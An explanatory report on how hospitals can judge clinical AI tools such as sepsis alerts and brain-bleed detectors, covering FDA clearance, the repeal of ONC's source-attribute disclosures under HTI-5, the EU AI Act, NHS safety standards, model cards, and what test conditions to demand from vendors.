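Supporters of sepsis prediction cite TREWS, from Johns Hopkins University, more than any other tool that has done well outside the laboratory. Henry and colleagues (2022) report that it identified 82% of sepsis cases across five hospitals, and that clinicians confirmed 38% of the alerts they evaluated. In a companion study, Adams and colleagues (2022) studied 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. The death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours.

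That kind of result is more useful than an AUROC, but it is not conclusive. The researchers did not randomly assign patients to a quick or slow response, and the cases that doctors confirm quickly may differ from the others in ways they could not adjust for. All five hospitals also belonged to the Johns Hopkins system, so the study shows that the tool worked at several sites of the institution where it was developed.

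Cleveland Clinic uses a sepsis platform from Bayesian Health, the company that sells TREWS. *Clinical Domain*, a guide for hospital leaders, reports the clinic's figures from more than 760,000 encounters. By those figures, the platform found 46% more sepsis cases than the clinic's older tools with a tenth of the false alerts, and its warnings came 5.7 hours before antibiotics. The clinic had validated the platform on its own patients before launching it more widely.

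## What do regulators and certifiers already check, and what is left to the buyer?

No US regulator requires hospitals to test a tool on their own patients before launch, though Cleveland Clinic did so. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews some tools once, for every hospital that might buy them. A federal rule requires vendors of health-record software to disclose how they developed and tested their predictive models, but only until 28 December 2026. Civil-rights law, accreditation bodies and European regulators impose other duties, many of them on the hospital itself.

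### What FDA clearance compares

Most AI devices reach the US market through 510(k) clearance. The maker chooses a predicate, a device already legally on sale, and argues that the new product is "substantially equivalent" to it. Both must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the difference must not raise new kinds of safety questions, and the maker's data must show that the product is as safe and effective as the predicate. A new kind of device with no predicate can use the De Novo route. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires direct evidence of safety and effectiveness.

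Suppose a company wants to sell software that flags collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. It would typically run the software on past images that radiologists have already read, then compare the sensitivity and specificity with those of a similar product, called the predicate. A good result shows that the software works about as well as the predicate on the images the company collected. The predicate's figures may come from different images, which can make the comparison inexact. And if many of the test images show a chest tube, the software could pass by detecting tubes instead of collapsed lungs.

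*How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu et al., 2021) reviewed the FDA's public summaries for 130 AI devices authorised between 2015 and 2020. For 126 devices, the only studies were retrospective, meaning the maker ran the software on data collected earlier. The summaries for 93 devices did not report testing at more than one site. Only 71 summaries gave a sample size, and the median was 300.

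A sample of 300 patients can support an overall figure but not precise figures for small subgroups. If 100 of the 300 have the disease and the tool finds 90 of them, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from about 83% to 94%. If 20 of those 100 were scanned on the make of machine a particular hospital owns, and the tool finds 18 of them, the interval for that machine runs from about 70% to 97%.

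*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker et al., 2025) found a similar pattern among 903 devices. The summaries described a clinical performance study for 505 devices, but identified only 41 of those studies as prospective and 12 as randomised. Both counts rely on public summaries, and the FDA's reviewers see more than the agency publishes, so a missing figure doesn't prove that the maker ran no test. But the buyer sees only the summary unless the vendor provides the rest.

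Some faults come to light after authorisation. Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, linked 60 of 950 AI devices to 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and the most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement. Recalled devices often had no reported clinical validation. That doesn't prove better testing would have prevented the recalls, since companies with more customers also receive more fault reports. A recall can be as minor as a software correction. But a tool that misses more cases at one hospital because the scanners there are older might never be recalled, because someone first has to notice the pattern and report it.

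### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

A maker that significantly changes a cleared device normally needs a new FDA review. Since late 2022, the law has let makers submit a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews along with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the maker will develop and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. The maker can then release changes that follow the plan without another FDA review.

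A plan for the X-ray software might allow the company to retrain the model on images from additional scanner brands, as long as sensitivity and specificity on a fixed test set stay above stated limits. This lets the company fix a known weakness faster. But D'Amour and colleagues' results imply that a new version could meet every limit in the plan and still do worse at one hospital.

Plans can also allow versions adapted to individual sites. In either case, a hospital can't determine from a clearance number which version it is running or whether its own test results still apply. It needs the version number and notice of each change, and it can require both in the contract.

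### Decision support outside FDA review

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted decision-support software that meets four conditions from the definition of a medical device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that the software must not analyse medical images or signals, and must work from medical information of the kind found in charts or guidelines. It must also support a health professional's decision, and let that professional review the basis for a recommendation without relying mainly on the software.

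The first condition keeps image readers under FDA review. Software that only drafts a clinical note usually falls outside it, because it documents care rather than recommending it. Risk scores are harder to classify. The FDA's 2022 guidance classified software as a device if it warns of a time-critical condition such as sepsis, because staff who must act quickly can't check how the software reached its warning. By then, hospitals had been using Epic's first sepsis model without FDA clearance since 2018.

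On 6 January 2026, the FDA replaced that guidance, which had excluded software from the exemption if it offered a single recommendation instead of a set of options. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the agency now exercises "enforcement discretion" when only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. That means the FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements, even though the software may legally be a device. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) points out that the FDA doesn't define "clinically appropriate", which leaves vendors to make the first judgement about their own products.

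The revision did not change the statute, so a professional must still be able to review the basis for the recommendation. A nurse using version 2 of the Epic model could see which chart entries raised the score, but could hardly retrace the calculation through all its decision trees before responding to an alert.

The FDA made these changes without asking for public comment, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls unusual for revisions of this size. The agency also withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software the same day, according to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness*. In that guidance, the FDA had asked makers to show that the software's output relates to a real clinical condition, that the software calculates it correctly, and that the result serves its purpose in the intended patients.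 A hospital can still ask for evidence of all three.

A vendor's statement that its product "complies with FDA rules" could mean that the FDA cleared it, that the vendor considers it exempt, or that the FDA has chosen not to enforce the rules. The FDA reviews the vendor's evidence only in the first case. A hospital should ask the vendor to state in writing which case applies and, if the tool is cleared, which intended use and version the clearance covers.

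### The 31 source attributes

Hospitals had another source of information about predictive tools inside record software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies electronic health record products, and hospitals need certified software to take part in Medicare's interoperability programmes. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2024), the rule known as HTI-1, added a requirement to disclose 31 facts, called source attributes, about predictive tools. The requirement took effect at the start of 2025.

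| Subject | Number | What the vendor has to describe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer and output | 4 | Developer's contact details; source of funding; what value the tool produces; whether it is a prediction, recommendation or other output |
| Purpose | 4 | Intended use; intended patients; intended users; role in the decision |
| Cautions | 2 | Tasks, situations or patients to avoid; known risks and limitations |
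| Development data | 4 | Who was included and excluded; whether inputs include demographic, social or health-status data; how representative the patients were; relevance to the intended setting |
| Fairness in development | 2 | Approach to making the output fair; steps to reduce bias |
| External validation | 4 | Source of the data; who ran the test; how representative the patients were; how the test was done |
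| Performance | 5 | Validity and fairness on data from the training source; the same two on outside data; studies of effects on patients |
| Monitoring | 4 | How and how often validity is monitored; the same for fairness; validity on local data; fairness on local data |
| Updates | 2 | How and how often the tool is updated; how often faults in performance are corrected |

With these facts, a hospital could answer several of the questions that vendors left open in the British workshop reported by Evans and colleagues. For example, it could see whether the vendor or an independent team ran the outside test, and whether the training patients resembled its own.

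But HTI-1 required vendors to disclose information, not to test their tools. A vendor with no external validation or local results could comply by stating that the information was unavailable. The rule also let vendors choose the performance measure. A vendor could report a sepsis tool's AUROC without its alert rate, and could calculate that AUROC using billing codes that the hospital would never use to define sepsis.

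The disclosure duty covered tools that a certified software company supplied as part of its own product. If a hospital added another company's model, the record software had to provide a place to enter the attributes, but HTI-1 did not require the other company to supply them. Since most US hospitals with predictive AI use their record vendor's models, the rule still covered a large part of the market.

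Certified vendors also had to analyse and reduce the risks of their predictive tools in eight areas, including robustness, and publish a summary of what they did. HTI-1 set no minimum level of robustness, so a hospital could not learn from the summary how far performance might fall on its wards.

### HTI-5 removes the disclosure rule

ONC proposed to drop both requirements in December 2025 and released the final rule, HTI-5, on 26 October 2026. The rule cuts 14 of the certification programme's 60 criteria and revises seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). It keeps the decision-support criterion but shortens it. The deleted parts include the source attributes, the risk-management requirement and the duty to keep both up to date (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*).

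The removal of the attributes and the risk-management requirement takes effect on 28 December 2026. ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), sets a general effective date 60 days after publication and delays three of its instructions until 1 January 2027. The Federal Register published the rule on 28 October, so the sixtieth day is Sunday 27 December, and the rule starts the next day. At the proposal stage, ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* listed the decision-support change under the general date, not 1 January. *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), Nonalgorithmic's commentary on the final rule, also gives 28 December.

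ONC explained its reasons most fully in its proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (ASTP/ONC, 2025). Software developers had told the agency that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the attributes while caring for patients. ONC added that it had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had accessed one. It had also found no evidence that the disclosures had led anyone to remove a deficient algorithm or test one on local data.

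The agency also withdrew its estimate of the benefits, which it said were not appearing. In HTI-1 it had predicted that better sepsis detection alone would save up to $3 billion over ten years, because hospitals that could compare models would choose more sensitive ones. Developers had also complained that the duties applied to makers of certified record software but not to other companies selling similar AI, and ONC acknowledged that it lacked the authority to treat them all alike. It also cited a January 2025 executive order on removing barriers to AI development.

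Most commenters on the proposal opposed removing the attributes, according to Nonalgorithmic. Some argued that ONC had the wrong readers in mind, because hospital governance, procurement and safety teams were the ones who needed the information. ONC accepted that transparency had value but kept to its decision. In the final rule, it repeated that clinicians rarely opened the information and that compliance costs discouraged investment. It also said that algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule.

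The commenters' objection is a good answer to the point about clinicians. HTI-1's estimate of savings was based on the assumption that hospitals would use the information to choose between models, which happens long before a nurse sees an alert. The information also didn't have to appear on the clinician's main screen. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists a link or a drill-down menu as acceptable ways to provide it.

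ONC also argued that nobody could show the attributes had changed a decision. This point is harder to dismiss, but it is weak evidence that the attributes were useless. Hospitals had had them for less than a year when ONC made its proposal, and HTI-1 did not require anyone to record who read the information or how they used it. A purchasing committee that rejected a tool after reading its attributes would have had little reason to publish that decision. However, supporters of disclosure have produced no study showing that hospitals with the attributes bought better tools.

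Pennic reports expected savings of $1.55 billion for HTI-5 as a whole, so we can't tell from that figure how much the source attributes cost. The EHR Association (2026), which represents record-software companies, welcomed several of ONC's changes but didn't single out the one to source attributes.

Vendors can still disclose this information under HTI-5. A hospital can ask every bidder for the same 31 attributes in its tender, including companies that HTI-1 didn't cover, and write them into the contract. Hospitals that already use predictive tools from a record vendor should save the current attributes before 28 December, because the vendor may then stop updating them or take them down. The hospital could also compare the saved copy with the tool's later performance.

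### The nondiscrimination rule

The federal rule that ONC pointed to comes from Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. It bars health providers that receive federal funds from using "patient care decision support tools" in ways that discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. These include AI and simpler aids such as flowcharts and formulas, whether or not the FDA has reviewed them.

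Since May 2025, hospitals have had to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use any of those characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each of those tools. What counts as reasonable depends partly on the hospital's size and resources, whether it used the tool as the developer intended, and what the developer told it about possible bias.

The duty therefore falls on the hospital, although the vendor knows the inputs. One of the source attributes listed these inputs. After 28 December, a hospital that buys a proprietary score may have to get the list by contract to meet a federal obligation that remains in force.

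Complying with the rule also doesn't show that a tool is accurate. A tool could miss two-thirds of sepsis cases in every group without discriminating against any of them. The specific duty to look for problems starts from a tool's inputs, but a tool can perform unequally without using age or race directly. Version 2 of the Epic model, for example, had much lower specificity in older patients than in younger ones. A hospital would need to count errors in each group to find such a difference, because a list of inputs would not reveal it.

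### Accreditation and performance in use

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published voluntary guidance on the responsible use of AI. It did so jointly with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an association of health systems and technology companies. The two organizations ask hospitals to set up a governance structure, protect patients' privacy, secure their data, monitor the quality of tools in use, report safety events, assess risk and bias, and train staff.

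The guidance encourages hospitals to ask vendors how they tested a tool and whether the test patients resembled the hospital's own. It also encourages hospitals to keep checking performance after launch, with more effort for riskier tools. It doesn't set a minimum sensitivity, a sample size or a largest acceptable drop in performance. A national document could hardly set such limits for all hospitals, because they depend on what a tool is for, but without them a hospital can follow the guidance and still accept a weak tool.

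CHAI playbooks followed in May 2026, and a voluntary certification in June. The certification applies to hospitals, not products. It can show that a hospital has a process for choosing and supervising AI, which may reassure its patients and insurers. It is not evidence about any tool the hospital uses, so a vendor can't cite a certified customer as evidence for its product.

The FDA has also contracted with ECRI, a non-profit that studies the safety of medical technology, for work on how AI performs in use. Evidence gathered across hospitals could reveal faults too rare for one hospital to notice. But it would come only after hospitals had started using the tools, and an average over many sites could hide a problem at one of them.

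Buyers may also not hear about problems that an agency has already found. Medicare is running a six-state pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In the first three months, the agency in charge sent compliance demands to four of the six AI vendors without announcing it, according to records that Nonalgorithmic describes, which became public through a lawsuit. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. The pilot concerns payment, not bedside care, but a hospital can make the same comparison for its own tools only if it records both the AI's output and the final decision.

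### The European Union

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs a certificate from a notified body, a private organisation that governments authorise to assess devices. The maker has to supply a clinical evaluation and keep collecting evidence once the software is on sale. With the certificate, the maker can apply a CE mark and sell the software throughout the EU without a separate test in each country or hospital.

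The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI devices that need a notified body's review. These systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and perform consistently throughout their lifetime. The Act doesn't set that level for a sepsis score or an X-ray reader. It also requires training and test data to take account of the geographical and clinical setting where the maker intends the system to be used.

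The instructions for use are the most valuable part for a buyer. They must state the accuracy that the maker found in testing and that users can expect, the metrics used to measure it, and any known circumstances that could reduce it. Where appropriate, they must also report performance for particular groups of patients and specify the input data the system needs. For example, a maker that knows its software is less accurate on images from portable scanners would have to say so.

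Hospitals also have duties as "deployers". They must follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, and monitor how it works. If they control the input data, they must make sure it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. They must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, tell the maker about risks they discover, and stop using the system if it may be dangerous. These duties don't include an acceptance test before launch, although a hospital would struggle to judge whether its data suit the system without one.

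As adopted, the Act applies these duties to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to as late as 2 August 2028, and a month later it proposed moving medical devices into a part of the Act where most of the duties would no longer apply to them directly. With either date, a hospital that signs a contract in December 2026 can't yet rely on the Act for this information, but it can copy the list of required instructions into its tender and make them binding on the vendor.

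### The National Health Service

In Britain, medical software needs a UKCA or CE mark before sale. NHS buyers then apply the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria, a questionnaire on clinical safety, data protection, security, compatibility with other systems, and ease of use. A product can pass both checks without being tested on the buying hospital's patients.

Under the safety standard DCB0129, the manufacturer has to identify hazards in its product and show how it has reduced them. Under a second standard, DCB0160, the organisation that deploys the product has to do the same for its own setting, with a clinical safety officer responsible for the result. A hospital deploying a chest X-ray tool, for example, would have to consider what happens if the software misses a cancer or moves an urgent scan down the list.

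DCB0160 comes closer to a local check than anything in FDA clearance, because it requires the hospital to consider its own staff and working practices. But a hospital can record "the tool may miss cases" as a risk in its hazard log, and "a radiologist reads every scan" as the safeguard, without anyone measuring how many cases the tool misses. The hospitals in the English chest programme got local figures only after signing their contracts.

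### What each regime establishes about a particular hospital's patients

| Regime | What someone checks or discloses | What it establishes about this hospital's patients |
|---|---|---|
| FDA 510(k) clearance | The maker's evidence that the device is substantially equivalent to an earlier one | Nothing directly, unless the hospital supplied test data |
| FDA change plan | The maker's method for testing future versions | Nothing, unless the plan includes tests at this hospital |
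| Exempt decision support | No FDA review before sale | Nothing |
| HTI-1 source attributes, until 28 December 2026 | The vendor's account of its data, tests and monitoring | Whether the test patients were similar, and local results if the vendor has any |
| US nondiscrimination rule | The hospital's efforts to find and reduce discrimination | Possible unequal treatment, but not overall accuracy |
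| Joint Commission and CHAI certification | The hospital's process for governing AI | Nothing about a given tool, unless that process includes a local test |
| EU device rules and AI Act | The maker's clinical evidence and, once the Act's duties apply, its stated accuracy and limits | Whether the hospital falls within the tested conditions, but not how the tool performs there |
| NHS criteria and safety standards | Product safety, security and data protection; hazards in the hospital's own setting | Which local failures could cause harm, but not how often they occur |

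## What should the vendor disclose about how the tool was tested?

When the federal rule on source attributes lapses on 28 December 2026, US hospitals will have to ask vendors for most details of how a tool was tested. A reported sensitivity or AUROC depends on the version of the tool, the patients it was tested on, the definition of the right answer and, for sensitivity, the threshold used. Without these details, a hospital can't tell whether to expect the same result on its own patients.

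### The conditions behind a result

| What the vendor should state | Error it can expose |
|---|---|
| Sites and dates of the test | The test hospitals differ from the buyer's, or care has changed since |
| Patients included and excluded | The vendor left out difficult cases |
| Equipment and record software | The tool has never handled data from the buyer's scanners or records |
| Definition and timing of the outcome | The tool got credit for predicting billing codes, or for alerts that came after treatment began |
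| Prevalence in the test set | The buyer will see a different share of correct alerts |
| Whether training and test data came from separate patients and separate sites | The model had already seen the test patients, or had learned to recognise the hospitals |
| Threshold, and when the vendor chose it | The vendor picked it after seeing the results, or the buyer will use another |
| Handling of missing or unreadable inputs | Failures don't count in the accuracy figures |
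| Confidence intervals | The test was too small to support the claim |
| Results by site and by patient group | The average hides a place or group where the tool does badly |
| Known failures | The buyer would otherwise discover them on its own patients |
| Version tested | The results belong to a product that is no longer on sale |

A test at Emory University illustrates several of these conditions. *Real-World Performance Evaluation of a Commercial Deep Learning Model for Intracranial Hemorrhage* (Chavoshi, Mansuri and colleagues, 2025) studied a tool that looks for bleeding inside the skull on CT scans. Across 48,208 scans, the tool found 81.5% of bleeds, compared with 93.6% in the test behind its FDA clearance. The tool may do worse at Emory, but the difference could have other explanations.

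The mix of bleed sizes could account for the whole gap. The tool found 95.9% of bleeds larger than 10 mm but only 75.2% of small ones. If those two groups cover every bleed, about 70% of Emory's were small. The same tool would score 93.6% on a test set where only one bleed in nine was small. A vendor could therefore raise the measured sensitivity by 12 points by including a larger share of large bleeds.

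The threshold may also have been higher at Emory than in the clearance test, which could explain why specificity was higher there (97.4% compared with 92.3%).

Independent tests need the same scrutiny as the vendor's own, including how they determine which scans show a bleed. Chavoshi and colleagues used GPT-4o, a language model, to determine this from radiologists' written reports. On 100 reports that specialists had labelled, its specificity was 97%. If it wrongly marked a bleed in just 1% of the 45,000 or so scans without one, about 450 of the 3,136 supposed bleeds would be false. The tool would correctly not flag nearly all of those, but they would count as misses, so a true sensitivity of 93.6% would be measured as 80.5%.

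Exclusions are easy to overlook. *Real-World Integration of an Automated Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (Antulov, Kusk and colleagues, 2026) tested a different bleed detector on consecutive emergency patients in Denmark. Using consecutive patients is good practice because it prevents researchers from picking the easy cases. But all the scans came from one scanner over three months, and the researchers excluded scans spoiled by movement. People with head injuries are often confused and can't lie still, so an emergency department would have to deal with the kind of scans the study left out.

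Developers can also get the split between training and test data wrong. Suppose a patient has five scans, and the developer randomly puts each one in the training set with 80% probability and otherwise in the test set. If one scan lands in the test set, the chance that at least one of the other four is in the training set is 1 − 0.2⁴, or 99.8%. The model may then do well by recognising the patient. To prevent this, developers should put all of a patient's scans in the same set. Keeping whole hospitals out of the training set also guards against models recognising the hospital, which Zech and colleagues found in pneumonia models.

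### What a model card leaves out

A model card is a short, standard description of an AI model. DIHI's *Model Facts* (2025), a template from the Duke Institute for Health Innovation, has spaces for the outcome definition, who ran the external test, and when a hospital should stop using the model. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) has a longer card and a public registry of completed ones. CHAI's *Health AI “Nutrition Label” Advances* (2025) explains that hospital committees often have to work from highly technical material and need a more standard format.

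The template in CHAI (2024) covers the tool's purpose, users, risks, development data and maintenance. It also has spaces for results on usefulness, fairness and safety, each with the type of test and a description of the test data. It has no separate field for the threshold, the prevalence or confidence intervals. Its definition of "prospective" could also mislead a buyer. A prospective test usually means one that follows patients forward in time, but the template defines it as a test of performance before real-world use, so a vendor could call a run on old records prospective.

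CHAI's example of a completed card describes another bleed detector, from the imaging-software company Aidoc, which had a representative in the group that designed the card. Aidoc's *BriefCase-Triage for Intracranial Hemorrhage (ICH)* is fairly informative. It reports a test on 220 scans from five US sites, with a sensitivity of 96.2% (95% confidence interval 90.4% to 98.9%) and a specificity of 94.8% (89.1% to 98.1%). It also states that the test used only scanners with 64 or more slices and excluded scans with motion or severe metal artefacts. A hospital whose scanner has fewer slices can therefore see that the result doesn't cover its equipment.

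The card doesn't give the number of scans that showed a bleed, but its percentages fit 104 scans with a bleed and 116 without, a prevalence of 47%. The prevalence in the Emory study was 6.5%. On those counts, 100 of the tool's 106 alerts in the test set would have been correct, or 94%. Yet Innolitics' *BriefCase*, a copy of the FDA's summary for the same tool, gives a positive predictive value (the share of alerts that are correct) of 76.6%. That figure fits a prevalence of 15%, which isn't in the summary. At Emory's prevalence, the same sensitivity and specificity would make 56% of alerts correct. A buyer could reasonably expect any of these three figures, depending on which document they read and what they assumed.

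The study also had little chance of detecting differences in performance between groups of patients, because the tool missed only four bleeds in the whole test. Aidoc found no statistically significant difference by age, gender or location. It lists the tool's known biases as "None" and the patients' race as unavailable on the same card. It refers readers to a user guide for the tool's limitations, so the hospital should request the guide along with the card.

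The card describes a version released in May 2022, and Aidoc says it periodically retrains the algorithm. CHAI recommends that developers issue a new card, tied to the software's revision number, whenever the results change significantly or they change how they build or train the model. A buyer should compare the revision number on the card with the one in the contract.

### The Health AI Partnership framework and Appendix G

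Mark Sendak, who used to lead data science work at the Duke institute behind *Model Facts*, thinks that model cards are too thin for procurement. As Healthcare Innovation's *Collaborative Develops AI Vendor Disclosure Framework* reports, Sendak sees them as a good summary for front-line clinicians, but says that people who buy and install a tool need much more detail. The Health AI Partnership, a network of health systems and other organisations that the Duke institute coordinates, brought together leaders from several institutions to set out that detail. They were already writing their own vendor assessments because vendors weren't telling them enough. Their AI Vendor Disclosure Framework, described in NEJM AI in 2026, is free to use and has five domains:

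- **System capabilities and intended use:** what the tool does, how people should use it and whom it affects.
- **System performance and compliance:** performance measures, possible biases, risks and regulatory status.
- **Data stewardship:** security, data quality, retention, and any further use of the hospital's data.
- **Integration requirements:** technical needs, staff, timetable and total cost.
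- **Lifecycle management:** the vendor's duties for support, monitoring and maintenance after launch.

The Aidoc card supports Sendak's argument, since a vendor can complete it without telling the buyer the prevalence. The card also has no field for some items in the framework, such as total cost. Sendak has since co-founded Vega Health, which aims to run a marketplace of proven healthcare AI, and so has a commercial interest in careful vetting. But a longer form won't help if its questions are just as broad, because a vendor could still write "95% accurate" under "performance".

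Appendix G of the Health Sector Coordinating Council's guide contains 101 questions, 69 of which concern AI. Only a handful of those 69 deal directly with testing. They cover how the vendor trained, tested and validated the model, whether performance differs between subgroups, what technical documents exist, and what clinical validation the vendor has done. None of them covers the prevalence in the test set or confidence intervals.

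A cybersecurity working group wrote the guide, which explains why its questions about data flows, subcontractors and rollback to earlier versions are more thorough than anything on a model card. But a vendor could answer all 94 questions addressed to it and the hospital still couldn't work out how many alerts to expect. The simplest remedy is to attach the twelve test conditions to whichever form the hospital already uses.

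### Checking a published study

Vendors also point buyers to published research. Aidoc's card links to a collection of more than 100 papers and conference presentations. Three standards can help a hospital judge studies like these.

TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is a 27-item reporting checklist for studies of models, such as sepsis scores, that predict or diagnose a condition. A reader can use it to check whether the authors stated where and when they collected the data, how they defined the outcome, how they handled missing values, and how uncertain their results are.

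STARD-AI (2025) is the equivalent checklist for studies of diagnostic accuracy, which include most tests of image-reading tools. It extends an older one that covers how patients entered the study, who or what decided the correct diagnosis, whether the researchers fixed the threshold in advance, and what happened to inconclusive results. The AI version adds questions about where the data came from, how the developers divided it, and whether the tool works equally well for different groups.

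PROBAST+AI (2025) is a tool for judging a study's design, which can be poor even when the study reports everything on a checklist. It has separate questions for building a model and for testing one, and both sets cover the patients and data, the inputs, the outcome and the analysis. The reader rates a test's risk of bias, meaning the chance that flaws in the study distorted its result. The reader rates applicability separately, because a hospital may learn little about its general wards from a sound study of intensive-care patients.

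The test of Epic's first sepsis model that counted every score up to discharge could satisfy a reporting checklist if its report stated clearly which scores were counted. A reviewer using PROBAST+AI, however, should notice the risk of label leakage from treatment orders. Applying these standards takes some training, and reviewers can't use them to find results that a vendor chose not to publish. A hospital can save time by asking the vendor for a completed checklist with page numbers, then checking the most important entries.

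### "95% accurate"

Suppose a company says that its bleed detector is "95% accurate and validated at leading hospitals". All the figures in this example are invented. After the hospital sends its list of test conditions, the company replies:

> We tested version 3.2, the version on sale, on every adult emergency head CT taken at four US hospitals between January and June 2026, except scans after brain surgery. None of these hospitals supplied training data, and no patient appears in both the training and test data. Two neuroradiologists read each scan without seeing the tool's result, and a third settled disagreements. We fixed the threshold before the test. The tool could not process 40 of the 2,040 scans, and five of those 40 showed a bleed. Among the remaining 2,000 scans, 160 (8%) showed a bleed. The tool flagged 144 of these (sensitivity 90%, 95% confidence interval 84% to 94%) and 92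 of the 1,840 scans without a bleed (specificity 95%, interval 94% to 96%). Sensitivity was 93% on scanner A (112 of 120, interval 87% to 97%) and 80% on scanner B (32 of 40, interval 65% to 90%). Most of the missed bleeds were smaller than 5 mm. We attach results for each hospital and age group.

Accuracy is a poor measure when most patients don't have the condition. The original claim was true, because the tool classified 1,892 of the 2,000 scans correctly, but a tool that never flagged anything would have been right on 1,840, or 92%.

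Suppose the buyer takes 10,000 emergency head CTs a year, all on scanner B, and 4% show a bleed. With a sensitivity of 80%, the tool would find 320 of the 400 bleeds and miss 80. With a specificity of 95%, it would also raise 480 false alerts. That makes 800 alerts a year, or about 15 a week, of which 40% would be correct. The radiology department can then decide whether it could handle that many alerts.

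The hospital can't yet tell whether the tool is sensitive enough. If it requires at least 85%, the result on scanner B is too low, but the test had so few patients on that scanner that the interval runs from 65% to 90%, which means between 40 and 140 missed bleeds a year. The hospital therefore has good reason to make the purchase depend on a test with its own scans, including plenty of small bleeds. It also needs a plan for scans the tool can't process. If those count as missed, the overall sensitivity in the vendor's test falls from 90% to 87%.

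### What vendors disclose in practice

The best evidence on how fully AI vendors disclose comes from US local government. The GovAI Coalition, a group of public agencies, has a factsheet with 23 open-ended questions for vendors. For *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) scored 39 completed factsheets and interviewed vendors and officials. Of the 39 factsheets, 21 gave no performance results, and 18 of those 21 named a measure without giving a number for it. One vendor that did give a figure wrote "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". Some vendors answered the performance question by saying how much time their product would save.

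The vendors explained what their products were for better than they described the training data. Sixteen factsheets got the top score for explaining the product's purpose, while 22 got the lowest score for describing the training data. Model cards in general have a similar imbalance. According to *Model Cards Revisited* (2025), nearly all of them state the intended use, but fewer discuss limitations.

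Hospitals may well get better answers from vendors than cities do. The factsheets covered products such as chatbots and permit-review software. Vendors could choose whether to complete them and expected competitors to read them. A hospital can require answers from bidders and agree to keep them confidential. But Sendak's account of why health systems started writing their own assessments suggests that hospitals have also had trouble getting good answers.

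Kuehnert and colleagues recommend using the factsheet to start a conversation, and relying on audits, pilots and other tests to judge quality. Follow-up questions can draw much more detail out of a vague answer, and the American Medical Association's *AI tool evaluation guide* includes some meant to test how open a vendor is. If a vendor writes "high accuracy", the buyer can ask how many patients the tool was tested on, how many had the condition, and how many of those the tool found. "We haven't measured that" is also a useful answer, because the hospital then knows what it has to test itself.

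### Trade secrets, cost and unread paperwork

Vendors told Kuehnert and colleagues that they feared revealing their methods. One said that a competitor could use a records request to obtain anything sent to a public agency. That is a fair reason to withhold the model's design or training details, but a weak reason to withhold test conditions, because knowing that 160 of 2,000 scans showed a bleed doesn't help anyone copy the software. Aidoc publishes its test results while keeping the exact size of its training data secret.

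The FDA's rule for software that flags urgent scans requires the labelling to include a summary of the test methods and data, the tool's accuracy with a measure of uncertainty, and results broken down by relevant factors such as imaging equipment. A vendor of such a tool can't reasonably call those facts secret. If its contracts forbid naming the test hospitals, it can describe their size and type, or give the names under a confidentiality agreement.

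Some vendors build on another company's model and don't know what data it was trained on. They can say so and still report how their own product performed in tests.

The objection that disclosure costs too much is stronger. A vendor that has already run a good test can write down the conditions quickly. But in Britain, as Evans and colleagues point out, vendors often have to sell to many NHS organisations separately, and answering a different questionnaire from each would be expensive, especially for a small company. A shared form would remove much of that cost, but the vendor would still have to pay for any test it hadn't run, such as one at an outside hospital. A hospital might accept the lack of such a test for a tool that only predicts missed appointments, but for a sepsis alert it is reasonable to treat the test as part of the cost of making the product.

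The vendors' best-supported complaint is that nobody reads the paperwork. ONC found no sign that any clinician had opened the source attributes, and members of the purchasing panels for the English chest programme complained of too much documentation. Kuehnert and colleagues also found that agencies often lacked the expertise to interpret technical answers.

Handing the whole file to doctors wouldn't solve this. *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI* (Goerss, Byskov and colleagues, 2026) describes interviews with 55 people involved in European healthcare. Hospitals sometimes left doctors out of the early stages of procurement to protect their time, and interviewees gave that as one reason some products didn't meet everyday needs.

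A hospital can instead have an analyst turn the test conditions into the expected number of alerts and missed cases, as in the example above, and then have the doctors judge those numbers in a short meeting. The hospital should also drop any question whose answer couldn't affect its decision. A hospital buying a sepsis score, for example, can drop the question in Appendix G about whether users know that they are talking to a chatbot.

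## What evidence from other hospitals and from stress tests should be required?

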